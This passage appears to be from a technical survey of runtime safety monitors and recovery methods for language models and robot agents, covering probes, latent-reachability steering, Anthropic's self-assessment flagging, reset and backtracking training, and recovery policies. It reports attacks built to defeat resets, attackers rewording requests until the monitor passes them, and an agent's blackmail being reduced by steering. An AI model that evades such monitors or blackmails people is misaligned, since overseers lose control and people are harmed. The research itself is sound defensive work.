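These results show that a probe can detect harm deep into an answer, but the harmful answers were easy to recognize. The researchers obtained them from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and they averaged over 3,500 tokens. After 500 tokens of such text, a probe has far more evidence of harm than it would in a safety leaflet with a single harmful sentence.

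Each Any-Depth Alignment check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is, because it reuses the generator's stored computation. A separate guardrail that rereads the whole text needs nearly 500 milliseconds at 10,000 tokens. If the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds and is checked every 25 tokens, Any-Depth Alignment spends 5% as much time checking as generating, while the separate guardrail at that length spends about as much time on checking as the model does on generating. Any-Depth Alignment requires control over the software that runs the model, and the probe version also requires access to the activations. On its own, the method produces only a late refusal.

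### Predicting where the hidden states lead

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the safety value function from control engineering to a model's activations. In their method, BRT-Align, the state $z_t$ is the activation at layer 20 for the latest token. The margin $\ell$ is 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, that the text so far is offensive. The value is the worst margin in the rest of the answer:

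$$V(z_t)=\min_{\tau\ge t}\ \ell(z_\tau).$$

The car's value function assumed the best possible driving. This one has no maximum over actions, because it predicts what happens if the model keeps picking the most probable token as usual. A negative value therefore means that the answer will probably turn offensive without an intervention, though an intervention may still prevent this.

A small neural network learns $V$ from answers that the model has already produced. One version works backward through each answer with an approximate Bellman equation, like the one for the car, but without a choice of action. A simpler version learns only from whether the finished answer was offensive.

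On Llama-2-7B, the backward version recognized 98.5% of the offensive answers but only 75.0% of the inoffensive ones. The simpler version recognized 96.0% and 84.0%, respectively. About 14% of this model's answers to the prompts in one test set were offensive. At that rate, for every 1,000 answers, the backward version would catch 139 offensive ones and raise 215 false alarms. But it gave warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, or 140 to 200 milliseconds at 20 milliseconds per token, which leaves time for a slower check to confirm the alarm.

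BRT-Align can also steer the answer. When the value drops below a threshold, it samples small random changes to the activation and applies the one with the highest predicted value, so a false alarm shifts the answer slightly instead of causing a refusal. On prompts that otherwise led to offensive answers, steering with the backward version made the answer inoffensive in 54.0% of cases for Falcon-7B, the lowest share among the models tested, and 84.8% for Qwen2-1.5B, the highest. Two earlier steering methods reached 11.7% and 33.4% on Qwen2-1.5B, although their answers stayed closer to the prompt. In one successful case, the model had been recommending a knife to a patient who spoke of stabbing himself, and after steering it asked why he wanted to do this. In another, steering replaced a passage about sexual violence with an inoffensive but useless one that asked readers to put themselves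 in the shoes of a snowstorm.

The same tweet classifier defined failure during training and scored the results, so these figures mainly show that steering produces text the classifier accepts. The classifier detects offensive language, so a politely worded recipe for toxic gas would pass. The state the monitor reads may also limit its accuracy. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that activations at the latest token separate harmful from harmless text much less clearly than activations at an inserted marker, so a value function that reads the marker might raise fewer false alarms.

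### Checking after the answer

A check that runs after the answer is complete has the most evidence to use but is the least able to prevent harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic runs on its own models. After each response, the software appends a short instruction for the same model to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether the model refused. It needs only a few more tokens because it reuses the model's stored computation for the conversation. A Chinese news report, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (凤凰网, 2026), puts the added computation at less than 2%.

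Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed.

The self-assessment comes too late for recovery in a chat, because the user may have read the whole answer by then. Holding every answer until the assessment is finished would prevent streaming and show attackers which requests trigger an alarm. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block answers in real time lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could keep rewording a request until it passed. Anthropic therefore keeps the assessments hidden and uses them to look for patterns. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts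 with several serious flags to the safety team.

Grouping flagged conversations by account makes a 1% false-positive rate much easier to tolerate. If false alarms were independent, an innocent customer with 20 conversations in a day would have about a one in a thousand chance of triggering three or more. They aren't fully independent, because a malware researcher will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. A human reviewer therefore still has to look at the account.

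Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that since June 2026 Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, and to improve its other classifiers. In one case, according to 凤凰网, a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

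## Training a model to withdraw unsafe text and continue

After a monitor flags unsafe text, a model still has to write the rest of the answer. Researchers have trained language models to both detect unsafe text and continue the answer by backtracking, which means discarding some or all of what the model has written so far and then continuing. The methods differ mainly in how much text the model discards and whose mistakes it is trained on.

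### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues use a reset token as the model's special token. The software returns only the text after it. The discarded draft stays in the model's context, which may help the model write a safer second attempt. The method assumes at most one reset per answer, which was usually enough because answers after a reset were almost always safe.

Each training example combines a request $q$, a safe answer $s$ and an unsafe answer. Safety datasets often contain both kinds of answer, but ordinary supervised training throws the unsafe one away. The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the part before the cut unsafe. The model therefore learns to reset as soon as the text shows a clear sign of danger, without wasting further tokens. If $u$ is this unsafe prefix and $R$ the reset token, the supervised loss is

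$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\Pr(R\,s\mid q,u)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\Pr(s\mid q)\bigr].$$

The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe prefix and then answer safely, and the second trains it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe prefix appears only as a condition, so the loss never trains the model to write it. Training the model to imitate the whole sequence $u\,R\,s$ would also have taught it to produce unsafe openings.

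The second stage uses DPO on two kinds of pairs. One kind prefers an unsafe prefix followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. The other discourages needless resets, by preferring a safe answer over one that starts the same way, resets and then turns unsafe. The two answers in a pair share their opening. If the complete unsafe answer is $u$ followed by $v$, the loss depends on the model's probabilities only through the ratio

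$$\frac{\Pr(u\,R\,s\mid q)}{\Pr(u\,v\mid q)}=\frac{\Pr(R\,s\mid q,u)}{\Pr(v\mid q,u)},$$

in which the probability of $u$ cancels. This stage therefore doesn't directly reward unsafe openings either.

In the preference pairs meant to discourage needless resets, the rejected answer both resets without cause and ends unsafely, so a model can satisfy the preference just by avoiding the unsafe ending. Pairs in which both answers end safely would isolate the needless reset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues mention this option but do not explore it.

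### What resetting gained and cost

The researchers trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on about 13,600 pairs, a tenth of them related to safety. They then used 1,033 requests from four safety tests to compare these models with ones trained on the same data without resets.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers without resets | With resets | How often the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
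| Llama, supervised only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, supervised and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma, supervised only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma, supervised and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

In both the preprint and the ICLR version, the abstract gives Llama's rate without resets as 6.1%, but the results table gives 5.2%. The abstract is probably wrong, since 6.1% is Gemma's rate with resets. On MT-Bench, which scores general helpfulness out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Llama Guard 2 selected the unsafe prefixes, filtered the training data and judged the final answers, so the safety gain partly reflects how well the models learned that classifier's standards.

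Supervised training alone barely helped because the models almost never used the reset token on their own drafts. They had learned how to use it, though: when given an agreeable opening to a harmful answer, the supervised Llama model reset in 66.7% of cases, rising to 98.9% after DPO. The models also began to reset their own drafts after DPO, probably because it directly compares resetting with continuing from the same point.

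Many of those resets were unnecessary. Without resets, Llama gave unsafe answers to about 5% of the requests, but when it could reset, it did so half the time. In one case, it withdrew a polite refusal to write a tutorial on fake news and replaced it with a firmer one.

On these safety prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second on average and reduced the throughput of useful text by about 12%. An operator can change how often the model resets by adding a bias $b$ to the reset token's score, which multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. A bias of −5, which divides the odds by about 150, removed most of the slowdown and kept safety at a similar level, while a bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers. In ordinary conversations the models reset so rarely that throughput hardly changed.

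A developer could instead generate two answers and return the safer one. Zhang, Chi and colleagues compared this approach with resets, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, which makes models less safe than always taking the most probable token. A single answer from Llama was unsafe 14.4% of the time without resets and 2.8% of the time with them. Even the safer of two answers from Llama without resets was unsafe more often than a single answer from Llama with them.

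The researchers also designed an attack to prevent resets. Against Llama, it succeeded in 21.0% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the version without resets. Against Gemma, it succeeded in 27.5%, compared with 82.0%. Resetting still helped against an attacker who knew about it, but the researchers describe all their models as far from adequately robust.

### Removing only the bad passage

A full reset suits a request that is harmful throughout, because the draft contains nothing worth keeping, but it wastes useful text when a long answer contains only one bad sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and one offensive comment.

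The BSAFE method lets a model correct a passage in place. The model writes a backtrack marker, repeats the unsafe passage exactly, writes a replace marker and a safe replacement, and then continues the answer. Each safety policy can have its own markers, so an operator can turn down one kind of correction without affecting the others, for instance for a medical researcher who needs text that a general policy on medical advice would remove.

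Gemma 2 27B wrote 128,000 question-and-answer pairs for training, in which a good answer turns harmful at some point, along with safe replacements for the harmful parts. The researchers then tested four small models by giving them the start of a harmful answer. On 300 requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, BSAFE reduced the rate of unsafe continuations from 61.0–77.0% to 5.0–6.3%.

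The generated training data made the answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model compare answers from a BSAFE-trained model, which was trained on such data, with answers from an ordinary model. The stronger model preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. The researchers therefore reversed the procedure, so that the model being trained first writes a good answer and they then insert a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the context. The correct continuation is the model's own original text, and the exact length of the passage to delete is known. A model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons, so its quality was practically unchanged.

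RLBF also shortens the signal for withdrawing text. The model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the output, and the model continues. Compared with BSAFE's format, this saved an average of about 73 tokens in each answer that needed a correction.

Supervised training on 300,000 such examples comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. A critic, which is another language model, checks each answer and determines the reward:

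| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | 1.0 |
| Removes a violation and continues safely and usefully | 1.0 |
| Removes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Removes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1.0 |

These rewards imply a threshold for backtracking. Removing safe text lowers the reward by 1.5, from 1.0 to −0.5. Leaving a violation in place lowers it by 2.0 compared with correcting it well. By the earlier formula for alarms, backtracking gives a higher expected reward when the probability of a violation exceeds $1.5/(1.5+2.0)$, or about 43%. A developer who considers violations much worse than needless deletions would have to change the rewards.

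Reinforcement learning made a large difference on ordinary harmful requests. Instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of them. Supervised training with the new data and the short command reduced this to 14% to 17%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 1% or 2%. But when an attacker had placed harmful text in the middle of the answer, supervised training alone did as well as the full method, with harmful answer rates of 3% to 6%, compared with 3% to 7% for the full method. The reset experiments had a similar pattern. Supervised examples teach a model to correct harmful text that someone else supplies, but the model needs further training to correct its own.

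RLBF still reduced the rate to between 2% and 4% with a weaker critic, one that was right 82% of the time on a small validation set instead of about 98%.

| | Reset | BSAFE | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text removed | The whole draft | The bad passage | The bad passage |
| Signal | One token | Two markers around a copy of the passage | Violation type and number of tokens |
| Safety training data | About 1,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers | 128,000 generated answers that turn harmful | 300,000 examples with inserted harm, then the model's own answers |
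| Unsafe outputs, without and with the method | 5.2% and 1.5% (Llama-3-8B) | 71.3% and 6.0% (Llama 3 3B, harmful opening supplied) | 27% and 1% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Effect on quality | Slightly up for Llama, slightly down for Gemma | Won 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary model | Within 0.3 points on four benchmarks |

The safety figures come from different tests, so they do not rank the three methods.

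### Counting the tokens in one answer

Suppose a model is writing a 500-token safety leaflet on cleaning products. The first 300 tokens are good. The next sentence, 25 tokens long, gives quantities that would help someone make toxic gas. The remaining 175 tokens would be harmless first-aid advice. Each method detects the problem when the bad sentence ends, at token 325.

With late refusal, the model stops after the bad sentence. If the software withholds that sentence, the reader gets the first 300 tokens but not the first-aid advice. A reset discards all 325 tokens, and the model then writes either a new leaflet or a refusal, assumed here to be 40 tokens long. With RLBF, the model writes two control tokens, a safe 25-token replacement and the remaining 175 tokens. BSAFE uses another 25 tokens to repeat the bad sentence.

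| Method | Tokens generated | Discarded | Kept | Time at 20 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late refusal | 325 | 25 | 300 | 6.5 s |
| Reset, then a refusal | 366 | 326 | 40 | 7.3 s |
| Reset, then a new leaflet | 826 | 326 | 500 | 16.5 s |
| BSAFE | 552 | 52 | 500 | 11.0 s |
| RLBF | 527 | 27 | 500 | 10.5 s |

Late refusal is fastest and keeps more than half the leaflet, but it omits the part an injured reader would need. How much text a reset discards depends on where the problem occurs. If the bad sentence came first, a reset would discard 26 tokens and RLBF 27, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

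Partial backtracking also requires a more precise judgment than a reset. To reset, the model only has to recognize that something in the draft is wrong, but with RLBF it also has to count how many tokens back the problem starts. If the model deletes 15 tokens instead of 25, the first 10 tokens of the bad sentence remain in the leaflet.

### What the user has already seen

These counts assume that the software can still withdraw the text. For streamed text, Sel, Keshava and colleagues propose a small buffer. In the leaflet example, a 30-token buffer would delay the text by 0.6 seconds and hide the whole bad sentence, but it would be too small to hide all of a 60-token bad passage.

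A small buffer cannot hide a full reset, because the reset can come at any point and removes everything before it. The developer must either hold the whole answer until it is finished or let the user see text disappear. For the leaflet, a short buffer would still keep the dangerous part from the reader, since the first 300 tokens were harmless. It would not help if the harmful details were spread over several paragraphs.

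Deletion also depends on the software around the model, because the model's raw output still contains the unsafe passage. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can read everything the model withdrew.

A model doesn't need to withdraw text if it changes course before writing anything dangerous. *SafeRI* (2026) trains vision-language models to do this. Each training example starts with an unsafe answer, cut off just before its first clearly risky token, followed by a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The user sees a change of direction instead of a deletion. The method can't repair anything the model has already written, so it depends on the model noticing the danger in time.

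### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Products often hide these steps from the user, so a developer can correct them without withdrawing anything the user has read.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method for withdrawing unsafe text and continuing without retraining the model. SafeThink scores every reasoning step with a safety classifier. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink rejects it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model write the step again.

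The wording of the phrase matters. GPT-4 read unsafe reasoning and proposed candidate phrases, and the researchers chose the one that most reliably led to a safe next step while changing the model's predictions little. "Wait, think again" didn't work because it doesn't mention safety. Generating more candidates for the next step without the phrase also failed. Even the safest of 20 attempts stayed below the threshold, whereas two attempts were enough with the phrase. The researchers conclude that the models could still reason safely, but the attacks had made safe steps extremely improbable.

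On five reasoning models that accept images, SafeThink reduced the average attack success rate from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at 63.5%. It added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to answers that originally took roughly 7 to 9 seconds. The researchers also tested allowing the correction only in the first few reasoning steps. In the three cases they examined, most of the benefit came from the first one to three steps. The harmful aim of these attacks is stated or implied at the start, so the result may not hold for tasks in which the danger appears late. The researchers also chose the corrective phrase using samples from the same four attack collections used in the tests.

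*Steering models by editing their chain of thought* compares three ways of changing the reasoning as the model writes it. The first replaces certain words with prepared text whenever they appear. The second inserts the prepared text at random points. The third regenerates a passage until it no longer contains the unwanted words. Random insertion worked best in most of the five settings, which included reducing blackmail by an agent. Regeneration did not help in any of them, because the model expressed the same plan in different words. Repeated sampling likewise failed to find safe steps in SafeThink.

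Surprisingly, random insertion beat a method that waits for a warning sign, perhaps partly because the word lists were poor monitors. In one setting, the detector missed the relevant passage in 83% of 30 failed attempts. Random insertion needs no monitor, but it also interrupts reasoning that was going well. Edits to the reasoning can also push a model toward harmful behaviour, so developers must prevent users from making them.

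A model can also be trained to make such corrections itself. In *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a streaming guardrail checks the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. When it flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the prefix. The model later continues from these stored prefixes and is rewarded if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, not a refusal. New prefixes replace the oldest ones, so the model keeps training on its recent mistakes.

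*Self-ReSET* raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, from 56.0% to 95.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 82.8%, and a method that trains on fixed harmful openings reached 80.2%. The model still answered 96.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98.8%. A model has to recognize a problem to recover from it, and recovery was much harder when an attacker had introduced the harmful aim gradually into the reasoning trace. Two other models trained with *Self-ReSET* recovered from only 23.5% and 37% of these traces, compared with 3% and 10.5% for the best competing methods.

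### Models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model fills in masked positions over several denoising steps, so the start of an answer can mean either its first words or the first tokens the model fixes, wherever they appear. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals depend on both. Signs of refusal were concentrated in the early steps and at the leading positions, and tokens fixed early strongly influenced whether the final answer was safe. *DiffuGuard* reports the same dependence on early tokens. So diffusion models can also have a form of shallow alignment, even though they can in principle revise any position.

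In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of generation and concluded that the sampling method plays a central role in safety, separate from what the model has learned. They tracked refusal-related activations through each step of generation. In harmful outputs, these activations showed an incomplete recovery that was not visible in the text. A detector based on these activations detected previously unseen attacks, with less than a hundredth of the added computation of existing defences.

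Revising a diffusion model's text can also remove an unsafe passage's influence on what follows. An autoregressive model still has the passage in its context after a reset or an RLBF deletion. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks unsafe tokens again, so the model fills those positions without them. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters determines whether remasking is necessary. It runs only once, after the first block of text, which limits computation but leaves later blocks unchecked.

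*A2D* (2025) applies safety training across the whole answer, teaching the model to predict an end-of-text token at any masked position in a harmful passage, however much of the rest is already filled in. This suppresses the passage but doesn't replace it with safe text, so the result is closer to a late refusal than to recovery.

### Whether rewarding recovery encourages bad openings

RLBF gives the same reward to an answer that was safe from the start and to one that the model corrected. A model might therefore learn to begin badly, since it can still earn full marks by recovering. Suppose that it corrects a violation well with probability $c$ and otherwise receives −0.2. A bad opening that it notices then earns, on average,

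$$c-0.2\,(1-c)=1.2c-0.2,$$

which is $1.2(1-c)$ less than a clean answer. At $c=0.95$ the difference is only 0.06. The reward never favours a bad opening, but the better the model becomes at recovering, the less reason it has to avoid one.

When Sel, Keshava and colleagues prevented a trained RLBF model from writing its backtracking tokens, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original instruction-tuned model. Training had therefore improved the model's first drafts only a little, and most of the reduction in harmful answers came from corrections. The test is imperfect because it forced the model to continue from text that it would normally have withdrawn.

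The reset method gives a similar result. With a bias of −20 on the reset token, Llama's rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still below the 5.2% rate of the model trained without resets. This fits the training objective, which does not directly include the probability of the unsafe prefix.

A developer could discourage bad openings by giving corrected answers a slightly lower reward, for example 0.9 instead of 1.0. RLBF's learning algorithm compares several answers to the same request, so even this small difference would favour the clean ones. A large penalty would lead the model to leave more doubtful text in place. For example, if the reward for a corrected answer were only 0.5, the threshold for backtracking would rise from 43% to 50%.

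## Training a recovery policy for agents

An agent that has steered a car toward an obstacle or filled a shopping cart with the wrong goods has to recover through its next actions, whereas a chat system can delete a sentence that nobody has read. Researchers train recovery policies for such agents on recorded or simulated failures.

### Learning from staged accidents

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out which actions are mistakes by making them. If it tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge, someone has to clean up before training can continue. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) reduce such accidents by staging and recording some beforehand. A simple hand-written program steers the robot into the nearest obstacle from many starting points, or adds random noise to an arm's movements near a stack of blocks until something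 topples. The recordings don't have to show the robot succeeding at anything.

The recordings also don't have to contain many accidents. In one simulated task, an arm must lift a red block out from among others without toppling any. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps recorded for this task contained a violation, and the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps.

A neural network called the risk critic learns from these recordings and serves as the monitor. It takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the probability of a later violation, giving less weight to violations further in the future. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ violates a rule and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first violation, so the Bellman equation is

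$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr],$$

where $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If a violation is certain to happen in exactly $k$ steps, the risk is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$.

A threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ separates safe combinations of state and action from those that require recovery. In one navigation task, the discount factor is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.2. A collision that is certain to happen in four steps then has a risk of 0.18, so the robot carries on. At three steps the risk is 0.27, and the recovery policy takes over. It also takes over if there is a 50% chance of a collision at the next step, because the risk is then 0.33.

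The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the robot reacts. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more warning, but if it is too high, the critic rates so much of the map as substantially risky that it can hardly distinguish safe places from dangerous ones.

Unlike the safety value function, the risk critic predicts what will happen under the robot's actual behaviour, including its recoveries. That behaviour changes as the robot learns, so the researchers keep training the critic during practice.

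### Two policies and relabelled actions

Many earlier methods trained a single policy to do the task and avoid violations, typically by subtracting a penalty for risk from the reward. The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Recovery RL trains a separate policy for each goal. The task policy learns only to maximize the reward, and the recovery policy only to minimize $Q_{\text{risk}}$. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate of its risk is above the threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.

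The recovery policy has two versions. One is a network trained directly to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns how actions change the state, simulates several sequences of actions, and picks the one with the lowest total risk. The planning version worked much better in the tasks with blocks, perhaps because planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

Replacing actions creates a problem for the task policy. Suppose it proposes pushing the gripper forward, and the recovery policy pulls the gripper back instead. If the training record contains the action the robot carried out, the task policy learns about pulling back but not about pushing forward, so it may keep proposing the push. Recovery RL relabels the action, storing the proposed push with the result of pulling back. The task policy then learns that proposing a push in this position doesn't advance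 the task. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the robot carried out.

Without relabelling, the robot rarely extracted the red block. But relabelling teaches the task policy only that the push achieves nothing while the filter is on, not that it is dangerous. The filter therefore has to stay on after training, as a shield does.

Relabelling also suits only some kinds of training. The learning algorithm in Recovery RL is off-policy, so it can learn from actions another policy chose. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) assume that the policy in training produced all the data, so recovery steps can bias them. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove in *SafeExplorer* that a different treatment avoids this bias. The rewards from recovery steps still count toward the total, but those steps don't directly change the task policy's action probabilities.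 *SafeExplorer* also adds a separate term that makes the task policy imitate only successful recoveries.

The difference was largest where recovery was unreliable. On a simulated four-legged robot, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, SafeExplorer reached the target performance in all ten runs. Five other methods, including a version of Recovery RL adapted to PPO, never reached it.

### How often the robots still failed

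Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods for safe learning on six simulated tasks, four in navigation and two with blocks. They scored each method by

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}.$$

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. In the physical test, the arm of a da Vinci surgical robot had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, guided only by camera images. Over three runs of this test, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method.

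The ratio can hide how many violations happen. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, as does one with 9 successes and no violations. However, the separate counts support the result, since Recovery RL was generally among the methods with the fewest violations.

The researchers also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the basic block task, it was in control in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it, sometimes perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation. The critic had missed the danger, so a better recovery policy alone would not have helped. Where the critic works but recovery is hard to learn, the researchers suggest calling a human supervisor.

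Recovery RL has no safety guarantee, because its critic and recovery policy are neural networks trained on a limited number of examples. The critic outputs a risk estimate even for a situation unlike anything in its training data. If the critic were always right and the recovery policy always reduced the risk, the robot would stay out of dangerous states, much as in the Simplex architecture.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this weakness with a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its risk estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the evidence is thin. In a physical test, a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector over three hours of practice. With the same recovery policy, sessions averaged 35 unsafe events under an ordinary risk critic and 15 under the new one. The final success rate rose from 68% to 83%. With the evidence check switched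 off, the new critic allowed 32 unsafe events, so the check accounts for most of the reduction.

The new critic still made many errors in unfamiliar conditions, and it detected only 57% of the unsafe runs when the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu also state that their system gives no formal guarantee.

Recovery training can also protect a robot that already knows its task while it practises to improve. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that simulates the next few steps with a learned model of the world. They freeze both the monitor and the recovery policy before practice begins, because failures are too rare to provide much new data. Failures that needed human intervention fell by 73.1% on average, and task performance improved by 11.3%. Freezing the recovery policy is consistent with an experiment by Thananjeyan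 and colleagues, in which leaving out the training on staged accidents did far more harm than leaving out the later updates.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses a software agent's logs to calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the risk of irreversible harm. The guarantee requires stronger assumptions. The method assumes that a short list of yes-or-no facts can describe the agent's situation, and that handing control to a person is always safe, which isn't true in a car at speed.

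### How ReGuard learns from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues apply safety-focused reinforcement learning to language model agents. Their model, ReGuard, is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. They define failure by what happens in the world, not by the wording of the agent's output. The margin $\ell$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a car, and the budget minus the total price of the cart for a shopping agent.

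ReGuard estimates the worst future margin after each action. Let $z$ represent the text that the model has received, $a$ the action, and $s'$ and $z'$ the state and the text after the action. The training equation is

$$Q(z,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s')+\gamma\,\min\Bigl\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Bigr\}.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this has the same form as the Bellman equation for the safety value function. Reinforcement learning applies the equation repeatedly, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes the estimates converge, because each exact application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

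Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the margin stays at 10 metres until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −5. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is positive, which indicates safety, when the failure is more than 40 steps away. The effect is small in their driving test because a car needs only about 18 steps to reach the end of the track.

For driving, the equation also includes the distance to the goal, so a state counts as safe only if the car can reach the end of the track without a failure. ReGuard can therefore drive the car by itself as well as correct another driver.

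The monitor and the recovery policy are the same network. ReGuard trains the model's token scores to estimate $Q$. If the agent's proposed action has a negative score, the monitor raises an alarm, and the recovery action is the highest-scoring token among the most plausible tokens under the original model, meaning the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 90%.

This is enough when an action is a single letter or number. A model trained only for safety tends to produce gibberish when it has to write whole sentences, so for spoken-style advice the researchers blend its scores with those of the original model:

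$$\Pr(a\mid z)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl\{\tfrac{1}{T}\bigl(Q_{\text{base}}(z,a)+\beta\,Q(z,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1, and the weight $\beta$ is set to 38 because the original model's scores are much larger than the safety estimates. If the original model scores two words equally and the safety estimate for one is 0.1 higher, that word becomes about 45 times as likely as the other. With $\beta=0$, the original model alone writes the advice.

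Developers usually keep a model's language coherent by penalizing it during training for departing from the original model. Pandya and colleagues don't use this penalty because it would distort the estimates, and an estimate of zero would no longer mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### A cart with five removals

In the shopping test, an agent must bring a cart's total within a \$50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains nine items, priced at \$20, \$18, \$15, \$12, \$10, \$10, \$9, \$8 and \$8, for a total of \$110. Removing the five most expensive would leave \$35. If only the total at checkout determines success or failure, the value of a state is \$50 minus the lowest total the agent can still reach.

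The table follows an agent that removes the cheapest items first.

| Removed so far | Current total | Removals left | Lowest reachable total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | \$110 | 5 | \$35 | \$15 |
| \$8 | \$102 | 4 | \$37 | \$13 |
| \$8, \$8 | \$94 | 3 | \$41 | \$9 |
| \$8, \$8, \$9 | \$85 | 2 | \$47 | \$3 |
| \$8, \$8, \$9, \$10 | \$75 | 1 | \$55 | −\$5 |
| \$8, \$8, \$9, \$10, \$10 | \$65 | 0 | \$65 | −\$15 |

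After three wasted removals, the agent can still succeed by removing the \$20 and \$18 items. A fourth wasted removal makes success impossible, although checkout is one removal away. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would miss this because the fourth removal doesn't lead to checkout. It would raise the alarm only before the fifth removal, when every choice leaves the cart over budget.

A monitor that uses the value would intervene before the fourth removal. It would let the agent remove the \$20, \$18 or \$15 item, since each still allows a final total of \$50 or less, but would block the removal of a \$12 or \$10 item. The agent therefore doesn't have to make the best move.

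In Pandya and colleagues' test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each brought seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the 1-billion-parameter model from which they trained ReGuard. The result is encouraging for such a small model, but a difference of two carts could easily be luck. The task is also simple. Removing the most expensive item each time gives the lowest possible total, so a short sorting program would succeed whenever success was possible.

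### Driving by text description

The driving test is harder. Every half second, the model receives a text description of the car's position and direction, the road edges and two obstacles, and answers with a letter for left, straight or right. The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second and has no brakes. The table shows the results when each model chose every action.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
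|---|---|---|
| Policy with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step policy, trained on that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
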